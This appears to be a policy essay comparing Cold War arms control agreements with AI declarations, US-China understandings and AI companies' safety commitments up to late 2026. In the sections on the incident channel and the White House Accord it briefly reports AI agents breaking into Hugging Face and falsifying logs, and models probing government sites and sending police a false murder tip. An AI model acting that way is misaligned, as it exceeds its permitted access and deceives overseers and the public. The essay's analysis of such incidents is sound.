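The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement did not limit any weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one crucial letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach President John F. Kennedy. The next year the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, but the agreement did not require either of them to use it.

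The American and Soviet governments first relied on the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The two leaders exchanged about twenty messages within a week. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to explain why American planes were heading towards it. The Soviets might otherwise have taken the planes for an intervention. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Both governments kept using the line in later crises and paid to upgrade it, which is fair evidence that they found it useful. This doesn't show that the line prevented a war, since they could also have talked through their embassies, though more slowly.

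At sea the danger was more immediate, as American and Soviet crews followed one another closely, aimed guns at one another and sometimes collided. The agreement of May 1972, which *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* lists among the results of the Moscow summit, barred captains from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also required them to signal their intentions when manoeuvring nearby. The two navies agreed to meet every year to go over complaints.

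The American navy reported far fewer dangerous encounters in the following decade. We can't tell how much of the drop came from the rules, because relations between the two countries were also improving. The later record is stronger evidence that the agreement was useful. The annual meetings continued through the worst years of the early 1980s, after SALT II had stalled in the Senate, and the Soviet Union later signed similar agreements with several of America's allies. But the agreement could not settle disputes about where ships were allowed to go. In 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union.

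The agreement was thin in that neither side gave up much. Neither navy had to give up any ships, and neither gained much from near-collisions. The agreement still changed behaviour, since the harassment had continued mainly because there was no rule that both sides would follow.

### A ban without inspectors

Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, was therefore thin for the United States, requiring nothing that it hadn't already decided to do. It was deep for the Soviet Union, which would have to close a working weapons programme to comply.

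The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time the convention came into force, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes, to develop biological weapons on a larger scale. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but no proof of the programme's scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

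Some Soviet officials had assumed that the Americans were also cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention. Without inspections, the United States could not show them otherwise, so its renunciation of the weapons did little to reassure the Soviet government, whose belief mattered most. The convention has had some value as a norm, since no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s trying to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

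### A deep treaty with cheats

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap dozens of finished and unfinished battleships and to start no new ones for ten years. Downs and colleagues report that experts consider it the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems.

The treaty allowed the United States to convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. The *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* each weighed about 36,000 tons, about 9 percent over the limit. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian *Gorizia* were each 20 percent larger than announced. Downs and colleagues also cite the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 percent heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

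These violations were deliberate. The treaty did not define terms such as "naval base" and "fortification", which gave Japan room to argue about its Pacific islands, but the meaning of "ton" was clear, and the navies had the means to comply. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues quote, found that the United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and that domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about or suspected.

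The cheating was small compared with the dozens of battleships the treaty removed. The treaty's other weakness was an omission like the one in SALT I. The naval treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, and the navies promptly competed to build more cruisers until they agreed on limits at London in 1930.

### What the cases have in common

In both arms races, governments shifted their effort within a few years to whatever the agreement didn't restrict. The terms became stricter only after something outside the agreement changed, such as the price of a substitute or the leadership in Moscow. The Montreal Protocol was the easiest to adapt to such a change because its members could tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. The two procedural agreements lasted without penalties because neither side gained much by breaking them. The biological weapons ban had no more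 enforcement than they did, but it required one party to give up weapons it badly wanted and could hide.

These patterns are suggestive at best. Simmons (2010) warns in *Treaty Compliance and Violation* that almost every study of treaties has trouble separating a treaty's effect from the purpose for which governments wrote it, and a handful of cases can't solve that problem. People also remember these seven because of how they turned out. The Montreal Protocol is famous because it became strict, while hardly anyone outside the field remembers the Mediterranean Plan. The United States was a party to all seven. Five were largely bargains between the same two governments, and four of those five were made within a single decade.

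## What have governments agreed about AI, and what did it change?

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments have since issued more declarations on AI and negotiated one treaty, and the United States and China have reached several understandings with each other. It is hard to find a government that changed a policy because one of these agreements required it to. Some of the agreements still had effects, and violations of some would be much easier to detect than violations of others.

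| Agreement | What the signatories already did | What new duty they took on | Could others recognise a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | The US, China and the EU were already writing rules for AI | To study the risks together and meet again | No |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | The US and NATO had nearly the same principles | To adopt the principles and release some information about them | Only if a government published nothing at all |
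| Council of Europe Framework Convention, 2024 | The EU had just passed a stricter law | To protect people's rights when public bodies use AI, and to deal with private companies by means of each party's choosing | Partly, through reports and complaints, once it is in force |
| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | The US had a broader policy; China had not published one | To keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
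| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Promoted AI and shared research | None, since its projects are voluntary | No |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Spoke through embassies and military lines | To hold another meeting and open a channel | A missed meeting, yes; a withheld warning, no |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | The Pentagon said that a human was always in the loop | Unclear, as neither side has published a text | No |

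### Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first global summit on AI safety, which the British government hosted. The signatories agreed to identify shared risks, build a scientific understanding of them and develop policies to address them. They agreed to collaborate "as appropriate" and recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances.

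The governments with the most influence over frontier models were already going further than the Bletchley Declaration. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the US government. China had had rules for public chatbots since August, and the EU was in the last weeks of negotiating its AI Act. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. No other government could have shown that this broke the declaration, because the United States had never promised to keep any particular rule.

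The summit did lead to shared research. Governments there backed an international scientific report on the risks of AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from some thirty countries, including China. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second a year later. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test frontier models, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and others followed. The declaration deserves less credit for these institutes, because it didn't require them and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced Britain's a week before the delegates arrived. But he announced it in a speech about the summit, and might have moved more slowly without a summit to host.

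At a later summit in Paris, in February 2025, about sixty governments, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, although the statement, like the Bletchley Declaration, was not legally binding. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security. Their refusal suggests that governments expect even a thin text to be quoted back at them.

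A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China. More than eighty countries and international organisations endorsed it in total, nearly three times as many as at Bletchley. By then the summits had moved away from catastrophic risk towards access to AI, economic growth and skills. The declaration's projects include a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. These could help a ministry that can't afford to write its own tests, but all of them are voluntary. The summit declarations gained signatories as their safety content shrank, which fits the suspicion of Downs and colleagues that broad agreements tend to be shallow. This is weak evidence, though, because the earlier agreements were already shallow.

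### The Political Declaration on military AI

In January 2023 the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons. Three weeks later, at a conference in The Hague, the State Department presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and invited other governments to endorse it. Nearly sixty had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

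Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not require a human "in the loop" for every attack, though people often assume it does, and it permits a weapon that picks and attacks its own targets once someone has activated it. Senior officials must approve many weapons of this kind before development starts and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

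The revised directive also incorporated five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020, and the State Department copied much of their wording into the Political Declaration. In both texts the military undertakes to minimise unintended bias, use transparent and auditable methods, give each system an explicit and well-defined use, and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. For the United States, the declaration therefore codified existing policy. It did the same for many of the other endorsers, since NATO had adopted similar principles in 2021. On paper, the declaration meant the most change for countries such as Liberia and Malawi, which endorsed it in 2023 and presumably had no policy on military AI and little military AI to regulate.

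The State Department left the directive's strictest part, the two rounds of approval, out of the declaration. Senior officials need only oversee high-consequence uses "effectively and appropriately". The version American diplomats presented in The Hague had a clause on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but they dropped it before other governments endorsed the text that November.

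Endorsing governments promise to release "appropriate" information about how they apply the declaration, and in March 2024 they began meeting to compare their practices. Nobody reviews what they do. An outsider could see that a government had published no policy, but could not tell whether its army's tests were rigorous. The terms are so general that the United States could loosen its own rules much further and still comply. Even the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 is probably consistent with the declaration.

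### A binding treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature. The convention is the first binding treaty on AI and the only binding agreement in the table. The EU, the United States and Britain signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025.

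The convention mainly covers the use of AI by public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Each party must assess and limit the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must keep enough information about a system for people to challenge decisions that seriously affect them, and it must give them somewhere to complain. For example, if a welfare office uses software to refuse benefits, the claimant should be able to find this out and contest the result. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

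Other private companies come under a looser rule. Each party can either apply the convention's obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. This was a compromise. According to press reports at the time, the United States, which negotiated as an observer, wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector, while the EU wanted it to cover companies too.

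The convention does not cover national defence. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as they respect international law and their own democratic institutions. The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. The treaty could therefore have little bearing on a company training a frontier model or an army adopting it.

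The EU had the least to change because its AI Act, a longer and stricter law, had entered into force a month before the EU signed the convention. The European Commission planned to implement the convention through that law. The convention could require more change in a country without such a law, but how much would depend on which "appropriate measures" the country chose for its companies. Like the SALT I freeze, the convention is legally binding but imposes a light burden, at least for frontier models.

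A breach would be easier to spot than under any of the declarations, because parties must report on their progress within two years of joining and each must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. No international court would rule on disputes, so the parties would have to settle them by negotiation or other peaceful means.

The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. At the end of 2025, more than a year after the first signatures, too few had done so. Until a treaty is in force, a government that has signed it and intends to ratify it only has to avoid acts that would defeat its purpose. The United States is unlikely to ratify under Trump, whose science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejects any "globalist scheme of control" for AI.

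### From Lima to Washington

China has joined neither the Political Declaration nor the convention, so it and the United States have had to negotiate directly on military AI. Their first result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' published accounts of the meeting include this.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American policy of 2022 went further, keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out. If a general believes a false software warning of incoming missiles, a human is still in control as the Lima statement defines it. China gave up nothing it was known to want, but it had not made this promise before, even though an American official had publicly urged it to that May. Neither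 government can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check whether it is keeping the promise.

The two governments had also held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but they did not hold another while Biden was in office. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks began in September within a regular round of trade negotiations, as the Chinese Commerce Ministry explained in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was an odd place for them because trade officials, though they meet often and have the attention of both leaders, don't run armies or test AI models. The AI talks could also stall whenever the trade negotiations do.

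Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the morning of his 24 September summit with Xi, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. The remark clearly signalled that he intended to reach a thin agreement. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, Xi proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

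American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders parted without a formal agreement on AI. Late that Friday night, however, the White House published a list of results that included AI. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Bessent had focused on the incident line in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before.

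### Comparing the two September texts

The American and Chinese governments each published their own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both, and they match closely. In each, the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to establish an incident channel, through which they would warn each other of serious AI incidents.

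The American and Chinese texts differ over a date and a name. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November", so a meeting in October would have kept only the American promise. The White House also used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and claimed that both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording".

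The two governments published different names for what they were discussing, which could matter if anyone ever argued over the terms. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and by that definition no incident so far would qualify for a channel on "super intelligence incidents". The Trump administration uses the term to mean AI, so the risk of a misunderstanding is small for now.

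Both versions share a larger gap. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not explain what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz added that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. According to Stan, the United States had proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security. Outside experts gave VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, different answers about what would count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

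The break-in at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, shows how much the choice of trigger matters. In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models got into its systems during a test and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to tell Beijing about the break-in. Chan's probably would not have, because no hospital closed. American officials could have argued either way about whether the break-in threatened national security, and they would have had strong reasons to decide that it did not.

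This reluctance makes an AI channel harder to run than the 1963 hotline. American and Soviet leaders used the hotline mostly to discuss crises that both could already see. Only one government might know about an AI incident, and warning its rival would mean admitting that one of its own companies had lost control of a product. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel survived would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

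Before either government can warn the other, it has to know what has happened. Triolo argued that each would first need a domestic system that obliges major AI companies to report serious incidents. It would then need technical staff to judge the reports. A government that took the channel seriously would therefore have to regulate its own companies, which neither text mentions. Without such a system, the channel would only add another phone line to the several the two countries already had, and those don't always help. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

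Kratsios warned against reading too much into the September results, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported.

### The Shenzhen understanding

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to avoid "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned that both sides should have no illusions about their differences.

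Exchanging testing methods would go further than exchanging views. If American and Chinese evaluators ran the same tests for a model's ability to attack a power grid, for example, each government would better understand what the other meant by a dangerous model. But sharing methods would also let a rival see what a government knows how to look for. Bessent had also described an expectation rather than a commitment.

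Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described it in three ways: humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

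These rules would apply differently to the same strike. Suppose an officer launches a drone that then finds and destroys a truck by itself. If humans must take part in any decision that AI makes, the strike would break the rule because no human helped choose the truck. If the rule covers only major actions, destroying one truck is probably too minor to count. If it covers only the launch of a major operation, it wouldn't apply to the drone's choice of target.

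The widest of these readings would make the understanding substantive, because Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that choose their own targets and the Pentagon would have to change its policy. The narrower readings would require no change. The administration more likely means one of these, since Bessent runs the Treasury and announced no change to military policy.

It is not certain that China agreed to any of the three. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes an account by Xinhua, the state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm it, because Xi's words, as quoted, are about AI in general. VOA noted that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen's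 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. If Beijing later denies having agreed to it, Washington could cite only an American official's television interview.

An unwritten promise can still be meaningful. Bush and Gorbachev had no treaty in 1991 either, but each made his promise publicly and in his own name. The Lima statement is a closer comparison. It was narrower than the Shenzhen understanding, but Biden and Xi both published it.

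The word "involved" is the other weak point. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. He argued that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes is involved, even with only six seconds to consider each one. Competition between the two countries would push both militaries to give that officer less time, although Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition.

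### Guardrails, and what followed

On the day of the CNBC interview, Trump went further than Bessent and told reporters at the White House that he and Xi were going to "do some joint guardrails" on AI because the technology might be "too super". Eight weeks earlier he had said he did not expect this. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American radio network NPR, calls the joint guardrails a new move for Trump. But nobody announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The report says the trip as a whole produced agreements to keep talking rather than concrete changes.

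By early December there was no public report that the exchange promised for November had taken place or that the incident channel was working. The meeting in Shenzhen may have served as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. If so, two leaders with many other things to discuss took the place of specialists. Neither government has named the officials who would answer a call about an AI incident.

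The two militaries were much more specific about their own contacts. The governments had also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Defence officials then met on the subject in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, as The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported. The meetings resemble the yearly ones under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Even here progress has been slow. The militaries have not yet finished a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree with each other.

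Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. He argued that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has reason to fear that a limit would make it lose the race. He still saw some value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings was a little more hopeful, telling VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

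So far, events have supported McGuire's view more than Sisson's. The November meeting produced broader promises than the September one, but in a weaker form, and the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips the same week. The main evidence for Sisson's view is Trump's remark about guardrails, which may prove significant. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing and choose among Bessent's three versions of it.

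## What have AI companies promised together, and have they kept to it?

AI companies have made four sets of joint safety promises: to the White House in July 2023, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, through a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. All four required little of the most careful signatories and more of the others. Researchers have scored compliance with the first set in detail, and the average company could show that it had kept about half of those promises.

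### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first eight commitments. They promised to red-team their models (have people attack a model to see what harm it can do) and to share what they learned with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four covered labels for AI-made sound and images, public reports on what each model can and can't do, research on social risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

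OpenAI was already doing several of these things. More than fifty outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, OpenAI published a report on the dangers they found, and in April it began paying for reports of security flaws. Few companies labelled AI-made images at the time, so the commitment to do so required more new work from the leading companies. Some commitments were new to companies that mostly built on other people's models, while others, such as protecting model weights, hardly applied to them.

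The original wording covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so it covered no model the public could use on the day of signing. A company that never built anything stronger than GPT-4 would have had no obligations under it. When the second group signed, the White House changed the wording to cover models stronger than the company's own best.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers or had a programme to detect disloyal insiders. They looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 16 companies on every question, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only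 if it had published proof, so a zero may mean that it did nothing or that it acted but published no proof.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 percent and Microsoft with 73 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 percent. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent.

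Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent and its results section gives 22.9 percent, but the lower figure fits the company scores it reports. Withholding security details is partly reasonable, since they would also help attackers. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

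The highest average score, 92 percent, was for labelling AI-made sound and images, but many companies earned their points because they don't make such products. All sixteen earned the point for describing what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a US testing institute examine their models.

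These scores measure whether companies complied, not how much the commitments changed what they did. The automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a practice that began before the pledge could earn a point. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories did better because the commitments fit the way those companies already worked. The researchers recommend that companies report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

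Some of the commitments are also too vague to break. For instance, the companies promised to protect children, and Meta earned that point by working with two child-protection groups, although encryption makes some of the abuse on its platforms impossible to detect. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step and did not subtract points for conduct that worked against a commitment, so a stricter rubric would have produced lower scores.

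### Seoul and the frameworks that followed

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul included firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, each company had to set its own thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and it promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the signatories. Four more companies had joined by the Paris summit.

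Anthropic published such a framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind four days before the Seoul announcement. For these three, the pledge codified what they had already done. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had no such framework until the days around the Paris summit, when all four published one. They are unlikely to have chosen the same fortnight independently, so the deadline very likely changed when they published, and perhaps whether they did.

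Some Seoul signatories missed the deadline. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026. That count was not specifically of Seoul signatories, but even if all twelve companies had signed, eight of the twenty signatories would still have had no framework a year after the deadline.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it. The document xAI released in Paris was a draft that applied only to future models. The company promised a final version within three months but took six, and meanwhile released a new flagship model, Grok 4, without a safety report. Google had a framework well before the deadline, yet it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report, a brief one, about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google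 of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and the pledge is too vague about when and how companies must report for either side to prove its case.

A company can also stay within its framework by loosening the requirements. In May 2025 Anthropic put its third level of safeguards into effect for the first time. The same month, it narrowed that level's security requirements so that they no longer covered theft of model weights by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that this made little difference to the risk because so few employees could carry out such a theft. That may be right, but the other signatories had no say in the change.

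Four leading developers had also made a more specific promise at Bletchley, to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to do so. This promise was unusually easy to check because the British testers knew whether they had been given access. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

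### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public more about their systems, and support safety research. The list overlaps a good deal with the American and Seoul commitments, and one signatory, Zhipu, had also signed at Seoul. But the companies set no deadline for publishing a safety framework.

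Part of the pledge was already law. Since August 2023, Chinese companies had needed to assess a chatbot's security before offering it to the public, though officials cared mostly about forbidden content. Tests for other dangers, such as help with weapons, were newer to most of these companies, as was discussing them in public. The month after the pledge, DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous abroad, with a technical report that contained no substantial safety evaluation. DeepSeek added one when *Nature* published a revised version in September 2025, after peer reviewers had asked for more. The journal seems to have influenced DeepSeek's disclosure more than the pledge did, but one company is weak evidence about all seventeen. There seems to be no scorecard like the one for the White House commitments.

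### The Accord's four layers

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It says each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and keep them from hacking other systems. An appointed internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator are both to check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board is to oversee all this.

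The Accord contains no penalties. When asked whether it was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

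For two months, nobody outside the companies could tell whether they were acting on it. On 3 December, officials met the six companies and announced dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them, and the table compares them with what the two companies with the most developed policies already had.

| Layer | What Anthropic or OpenAI already had | First deadline |
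|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Both tested models for biological and cyber risks | A process by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Anthropic had an officer in charge of its safety framework and regular internal reviews | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Anthropic had promised a yearly outside review of its procedures | 31 December 2026 |
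| Board committee | OpenAI's board had had a safety committee since 2024 | An "aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Auditing is the layer of the Accord that demands the most of the leading companies. Anthropic's yearly reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether they worked. The Accord's auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls operate as intended, which is harder to establish and gives a company more to fear. Seventeen days before the signing, Anthropic had already promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much as an employee would have.

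The Accord probably requires more of Nvidia and xAI. Nvidia, mainly a chip maker, was among the eleven companies that scored zero for protecting model weights in Wang and colleagues' study. xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, whose board presumably had no committee on AI safety. But a company can satisfy much of the Accord easily, because it doesn't name a single auditor for all the companies or prescribe a method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Until the companies work out common standards, which they are to do at regular meetings, each can hire the auditor that suits it best.

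From January anyone will be able to ask the six companies whether they have hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. It will be harder to establish whether the audits are any good. The models' behavior is not a reliable guide to compliance either. In October Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that Anthropic's models had tried to access government sites that month, and that one had sent the police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. The Accord's signatories had just promised controls to stop models from getting into systems in unintended ways. Such a failure suggests that the controls were inadequate, but a company that had controls and was improving them could argue that it had kept its promise.

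### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic made the clearest promise of any leading company. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft before continuing.

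This promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Few people noticed because the exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund criticize the company for not correcting the widespread impression that its promise was firm.

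Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes keeping its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, reporting on its models' risks every three to six months, and publishing a list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Strong protection against theft by governments is now in the second group. The unconditional safeguards largely codify what Anthropic already does, while the reports and goals are new.

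Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act once a model reached a threshold, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had become more interested in competing than in regulating. Some of the strictest safeguards were more than any one company could achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined its future levels of safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it concluded that this would defeat the purpose.

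Anthropic mainly argued that if it stopped and others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its influence on safety along with its place at the frontier. Williams and Freund give a further reason, that the old promise gave the company an incentive not to notice danger. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger an expensive pause, so employees had reason to find that it hadn't.

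Critics object that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts attention and perhaps regulatory scrutiny, but one that publishes a report admitting high risk and releases the model anyway may attract little of either. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could treat the change as permission to weaken their own. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outsiders review its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund share several of these concerns and add that, if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

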